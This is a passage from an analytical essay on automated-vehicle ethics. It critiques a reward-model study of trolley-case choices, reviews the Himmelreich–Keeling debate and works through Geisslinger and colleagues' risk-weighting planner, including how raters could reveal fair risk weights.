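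The missing left swerve doesn't fit the proposed motives either. The researchers mention omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by action more severely than harm caused by inaction. Raters with this bias would dislike both swerves, yet the planner went on swerving right. Self-sacrifice would mean accepting harm to the passengers, but the codebook counts only pedestrians, so the agreement score can't show whether passengers fared worse. The raters may also have disliked swerving left because it would take the car towards oncoming traffic. A count of the raters' choices could test all these explanations, but the paper doesn't give one.

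The paper is also inconsistent about the reward model. In the discussion, the researchers deny that the self-sacrificing behaviour came from a model failure, but in the caption of one graph they attribute the planner's declining performance to a reward model that had overfitted to noise in the preferences, a case of over-optimisation. In the other training run, the planner learned a rule the researchers call Kantian, under which staying on course was always correct. This doesn't rule out a model failure, because a planner that has stopped using one of its three actions can still learn to repeat another.

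The comparison removed the raters and the reward model together. A better control would have kept the reward model and replaced the two raters with artificial ones that always followed the codebook. If that planner had also stopped swerving left, the training method would be at fault. The comparison also used a result after two million steps from one run and the best value from another. Since 90.3 per cent isn't a possible score on 40 scenarios, the two figures may not measure the same thing.

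Even a perfectly trained reward model would not have shown whether the planner had learned the raters' ethics, because the agreement score compares the planner with a theory that nobody had asked the raters to apply. To find out, the researchers would need to compare the planner's choices with the raters' own in new scenarios. They acknowledge that their findings concern only these two people. Other evidence gives little support to the idea that people generally prefer to sacrifice themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues' participants became less willing to minimise deaths when the car was their own. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) bases the conclusion in its title on a virtual driving experiment.

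### Whether trolley cases are the right model

All 200 scenarios are trolley cases, in which an agent must choose between known harms. Himmelreich argues that such cases are a poor guide to the ethics of driving because they assume that a collision is unavoidable and that the car still has enough control to choose who is harmed, and these are rarely both true. At low speed, the car may have time to choose, but its passenger would probably survive hitting a wall, so the harms aren't equal. At a speed that would kill the passenger, the car has probably lost the control it needs to choose.

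Himmelreich also points out that a real car has to act on probabilities, and a principle for certain outcomes may not extend to uncertain ones. People's intuitions about such unfamiliar situations may also be unreliable. Another worry is that trolley cases suit machines that follow explicit principles, whereas engineers now mostly train networks. *The Ethical Decision Head* partly answers this last worry, since it trained a network on trolley cases without giving it a principle. But it assumes the car has an exact count of the pedestrians it would hit in each direction, which is the kind of certainty Himmelreich doubts.

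Keeling replies that an idealised case can be informative even if it never happens. No real gas is ideal, but the ideal gas law still helps to predict how real gases behave. In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated car could brake and let the crowd die, or save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist. Most people would think it permissible to brake. If they are right, reducing total harm can't be all that matters, and the difference between causing a death and allowing one may matter too.

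Probabilities don't make this work unnecessary, in Keeling's view. A car that acts under uncertainty might choose the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_i cr(\omega_i)\,u(a,\omega_i)$$

where $cr(\omega_i)$ is how strongly it believes that it is in situation $\omega_i$, and $u$ is the moral value of the result. Better prediction improves $cr$. Somebody still has to decide what $u$ should count, and trolley cases can help with that. But Keeling agrees with the critics that a car can't use trolley cases as instructions, because it won't know, for example, how many people are in the other vehicle. Philosophers should use them to work out what matters, then take the answer to the engineers.

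Nyholm's (2023) *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* shows that the dispute continues. But Keeling's defence does not support tuning a planner on trolley verdicts, because it relies on people comparing cases, asking what makes the difference, and proposing a principle that others can attack. Lawlor (2022) does this in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, arguing that even if one should divert a runaway trolley to save five people, a car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path unless it can do so without putting others at risk. The argument appeals to how moral and legal responsibility is distributed on the road. A reward model would receive only the verdict, so it could easily learn to stay on course for the wrong reason.

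Himmelreich would rather study ordinary situations, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view. Human drivers handle these intuitively, but engineers must decide exactly how much the car slows down. Across a fleet, a small difference in caution can add up to many injuries.

### Dividing risk by stated principles

Ordinary driving also distributes the risk of harm. When a car moves left to give a cyclist more room, it comes closer to oncoming traffic. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that automated cars make such trade-offs all the time, whether or not their designers intend them to, and that a simple rule such as braking doesn't avoid them.

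Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that makes the trade-off explicit. For every candidate trajectory, it estimates the risk to each person as the probability of a collision multiplied by the likely harm, $R_i=p_iH_i$. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends on speed, mass, the angle and area of impact, and whether a vehicle protects the person. An earlier paper by Geisslinger and others, in 2021, had argued that no single principle can divide risk fairly, so the planner combines four:

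$$J_{\text{risk}}=w_B J_B+w_E J_E+w_M J_M-w_B J_R$$

$J_B$ is the average risk to everyone involved, and $J_E$ is the average difference between two people's risks. $J_M$ depends on the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. $J_R$ gives less weight to the risk to people who are responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule. The weights $w$ determine how much each principle counts.

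Suppose a car is passing a cyclist and has two possible plans.

| | Risk to cyclist | Risk to passenger | Total risk | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| Plan 2 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.006 |

Minimising total risk selects plan 1, while protecting the person at greatest risk or sharing the risk equally selects plan 2. Better sensors or more data couldn't settle this, because the principles lead to different plans even when everyone accepts the figures. With only the first two terms of the formula, plan 1 has an average risk that is 0.0005 lower, while plan 2 reduces the difference in risk between the two people by 0.009. The formula therefore selects plan 1 only if average risk has more than 18 times the weight of equality.

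The planner's version of protecting the worst-off is slightly different, because $J_M$ depends on harm but not on its probability. If a collision would injure the cyclist equally badly under both plans, and this is the greatest harm in either, $J_M$ is the same for both. $J_M$ would favour a plan that made the collision less severe, for example by passing more slowly.

Geisslinger and colleagues also set a maximum acceptable risk, which a plan may exceed only if no other plan is available. With a limit of 0.008, the car would reject plan 1 whatever the weights. In their own example, overtaking cyclists would be too risky, so the car stays behind them. Speed limits and minimum distances already limit risk indirectly, and stating the maximum as a number would let people argue about it.

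The researchers tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a "selfish" one that considered only its own risk. They left out the principle of responsibility, because the simulated traffic didn't react to the car, and weighted the other principles equally. The 100 highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists were clearly lower with the ethical planner, while the 100 highest risks to the car itself were similar. In the accidents, however, this advantage largely disappeared. The researchers attribute this partly to the small number of accidents and partly to errors in the risk estimates.

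The planner ignores age and gender by design, which is consistent with section 1e. But an older pedestrian is more likely to die in the same collision, so a planner that ignores age may fail to identify who is worst off. The responsibility principle is even harder to apply. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly differs from one who is fleeing for their life, and a car can hardly tell them apart.

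*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) reports that other planners usually treat risk as danger to the automated car itself, and proposes a planner that can minimise risk from any road user's point of view. Someone still has to choose that point of view. Geisslinger and colleagues similarly leave the weights and the maximum risk to a future social consensus.

### What raters could usefully judge

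Geisslinger and colleagues plan to study which weights people prefer. Raters would then have a narrower task than judging whether a trajectory is ethical. They can't tell from a video whether a cyclist's risk is 0.010 or 0.006, and crash data are a better source for that estimate. But they can say which division of a known risk seems fair, and their answers reveal the weights they prefer.

A rater who prefers plan 2 to plan 1 in the cycling example must give equality at least one eighteenth, or about 0.06, of the weight of average risk. Suppose the same rater prefers plan 1 to a plan 3 in which both people face a risk of 0.009. Plan 3's average risk is 0.0035 higher than plan 1's, so the rater must give equality less than $0.0035/0.009\approx 0.39$ of the weight of average risk. These two answers place the ratio between 0.06 and 0.39, and further comparisons would narrow it more. The public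 could then inspect and dispute that number.

Few people have an intuitive sense of a risk of 0.006, so raters would need to see the choice as something familiar, such as how much room the car leaves a cyclist when a lorry is coming the other way. In a similar task in Krügel and Uhl (2025), *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, nearly 11,000 people in eight countries adjusted the sideways position of an automated car within its lane. Their preferences were strikingly similar across countries, and cyclists' preferences didn't differ significantly from those of other participants.

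The similarity is surprising given the differences reported in *The Moral Machine experiment*. If it holds for other manoeuvres, countries may need separate models for law and custom much more than for ethics. But position within a lane is a simple choice, and people who agree about it might still disagree about when a car should give way.

Whom the researchers ask, and in what role, also matters. Plan 1 favours passengers and plan 2 favours cyclists, and surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that people's answers shift with their own stake. Researchers could ask participants to choose without knowing whether they will be the cyclist or the passenger. The Ethics Commission makes a similar argument about vaccination, that a policy is acceptable because it serves everyone before anyone knows who will be hurt.

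Some prejudices would remain despite that precaution. Himmelreich cites studies in which drivers' willingness to give way varied with pedestrians' age, race and income, and raters may share these biases without noticing. Swapping the pedestrians in otherwise identical scenes would reveal the bias in both raters and planners. The same test could detect bias caused by financial incentives. American courts base damages partly on the victim's lost income, so, as Himmelreich notes, a manufacturer has an incentive to make its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones. A planner could learn to do this from a reward that included expected legal costs, even if no rater wanted it.

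Raters can also report fear, which the risk formula in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner leaves out because it counts only the risk of physical injury. A car that passes 60 centimetres from a cyclist may frighten the cyclist badly even if it hits nobody. Cyclists know how close is too close for comfort, and a planner could learn that distance from their ratings while stated principles continued to govern the risk of injury.
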